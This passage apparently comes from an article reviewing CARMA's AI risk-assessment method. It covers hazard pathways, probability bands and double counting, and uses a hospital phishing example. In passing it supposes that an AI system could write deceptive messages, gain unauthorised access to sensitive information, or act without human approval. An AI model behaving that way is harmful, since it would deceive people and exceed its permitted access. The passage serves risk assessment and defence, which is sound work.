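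Next, the assessor looks for harm from competence and from incompetence. A competent assistant could write messages that fool nearly everyone, while an incompetent one assigned to filter the hospital's email could let them through. The two can also combine, as when a system is good at carrying out plans but bad at noticing their side effects. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and think these are also harder to test for, since the system hasn't failed at anything its designers specified.

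The assessor also asks how aspects interact. For example, knowledge of persuasion is much more dangerous in a system that can send thousands of emails without human approval.

The assessor then maps the hazard as a pathway from the system to the people it could hurt. At the hospital, a message leads to a stolen password, then to an intruder locking the medical records, and finally to delayed treatment. The assessor can work forwards from the system or backwards from the harm. Either way, they use reference tables to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement.

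The estimate draws on both theory and testing. For example, assessors can use theory to identify possible ways an AI system could gain unauthorised access to sensitive information, and testing to see which ones have worked. CARMA put the whole procedure into a workbook that combines the results into a "risk report card".

### How much the numbers can tell anyone

The estimates use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little history for exact probabilities. Aviation rules can require that a catastrophic failure be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour, but nobody can support a figure like that for a general-purpose AI system.

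Giving a band of probabilities is more honest than giving a falsely precise number, but the bands widen quickly when multiplied along a chain of events. Suppose that, in a given year, the chance that criminals target the hospital is between 1% and 10%, the chance that someone then gives up a password is between 10% and 100%, and the chance that the intruder then locks the records is between 1% and 10%. Multiplying the low ends gives one in 100,000, and multiplying the high ends gives one in 100. Three estimates that are each uncertain by a factor of ten therefore produce a result that is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

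A regulator could still use a range that wide to tell this hazard from one a million times less likely, but not to decide whether to allow the system. Aguirre made a related point to Filan about Metaculus, the forecasting site he started. He said that defining a question precisely had been more useful than learning whether the answer was 70% or 80%, but that the difference between 1% and 10% was huge. By that standard, carefully listing the hazards and assumptions may be more useful than the final figures.

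Wisakanto and colleagues give up some precision for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible when nobody knows where the worst risks are, but it fits poorly with their complaint that AI companies' safety policies sort risks into overly coarse categories. Their best reply is that a band has a number, so people can compare it with other risks and later find out if it was wrong.

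Adding up the risks is also difficult. The catalogue's categories overlap by design, which helps an assessor notice hazards but means that the same accident can fall under more than one. The phishing attack could appear under knowledge of psychology, access to email and harm to health services. Unless the assessor catches the repetition, the total will be too high.

Mallah is the corresponding author and is listed last of the four, a position that often goes to the head of a research group. The references suggest that he did more than supervise. The paper cites two forthcoming works with Mallah as first author for the full catalogue of hazards and for the idea of surveying every route by which AI could harm society. The catalogue also branches much like his 2017 map, though that map classified research topics rather than dangers.

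CARMA offers the workbook to AI developers, evaluators and regulators. No public evidence so far shows that any of them has relied on it for a decision, or that an outside group has checked whether two teams assessing the same system would reach similar estimates.
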